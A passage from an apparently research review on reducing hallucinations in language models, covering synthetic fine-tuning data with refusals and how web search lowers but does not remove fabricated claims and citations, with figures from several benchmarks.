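Both synthetic sets led to fewer hallucinations than the human questions, but with only 100 answers, a fall from 13 to 7 could easily be chance. Only the version with refusals had significantly more good answers than the original model. Adding refusals to the Llama data raised the number of appropriate refusals from 26 to 31 and produced no refusals of questions answerable from the manual. This small change had a modest effect, in the same direction as the effects of phi-4's refusal training and the unanswerable problems that Shi and colleagues added.

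The human questions were more varied than the synthetic ones but worked less well. Variety helped in Active Reading because a model that must store a fact benefits from seeing it in many forms. Here the model is given the manual and mainly needs to learn to keep to the text, which Lewis and colleagues think is easier with predictable examples. Their evidence comes from two models trained on equal mixtures of Llama's and GPT-4o's examples. The model trained on the mixture that was more predictable to Llama had 91.0% of its claims supported, against 88.3% for the other, a significant difference.

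### Leaving facts to search

If a model can look facts up, how many it remembers may not matter. Phi-3's developers recommended a search engine for this reason, and OpenAI pointed to browsing when it explained the gpt-oss scores. Search works well on short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-4o with search scored 90% on SimpleQA, compared with 38% for the model alone, and that GPT-5 with reasoning and search scored 95.1%. No synthetic corpus has come close to these results, and they leave little room for improvement because some of the questions are flawed.

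Search helps less when questions are long and specialised. The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding. A second model asks follow-up questions, and outside coding the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. A judge model looks up and reads each source, and a claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and 30% with it.

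These percentages are shares of claims, so they aren't comparable with error shares on SimpleQA. They also include true statements with misremembered citations, which is a strict standard for a model working from memory. The 30% that remained with search is more informative. Fan and colleagues found that models often cite a real and relevant source for a claim that isn't in it. One answer cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the benchmark's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

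Citations can also link to pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checked links from search models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For six of these models, between 5.4% and 8.8% of the links didn't work, though some of the pages had probably existed once.

Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Look It Up* (2025) compared answers to the same questions with and without search. Of the questions GPT-5 chose to search for, it had answered 237 correctly from memory, and it got 22 of those wrong after searching. Search corrected more answers than it spoiled, but many were wrong with or without it. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), search results helped five Qwen3 models detect and correct hallucinations, but the gains depended on the quality of the results and the model's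 ability to filter them. According to *SourceBench* (2026), an answer based on poor web pages will be poor too.

Lin and colleagues concede that retrieval beats memory by a wide margin on the tests they used, but they argue that searching takes time, storage and computing power, and that a model may be better at connecting facts it has learned than facts it must look up one by one. This possible advantage matters most for questions that take several steps, where the model needs some knowledge to search for the right thing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests search with such questions, and with questions about obscure subjects, because models rarely hold all the facts needed to answer them.

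Search mostly removes the errors that come from missing facts. But a model that fills gaps with plausible details can still do so when a web page lacks the answer, as some of Lewis and colleagues' models did with a television manual in the prompt. Training examples of declining to answer are therefore useful even for a model that never has to rely on its memory.
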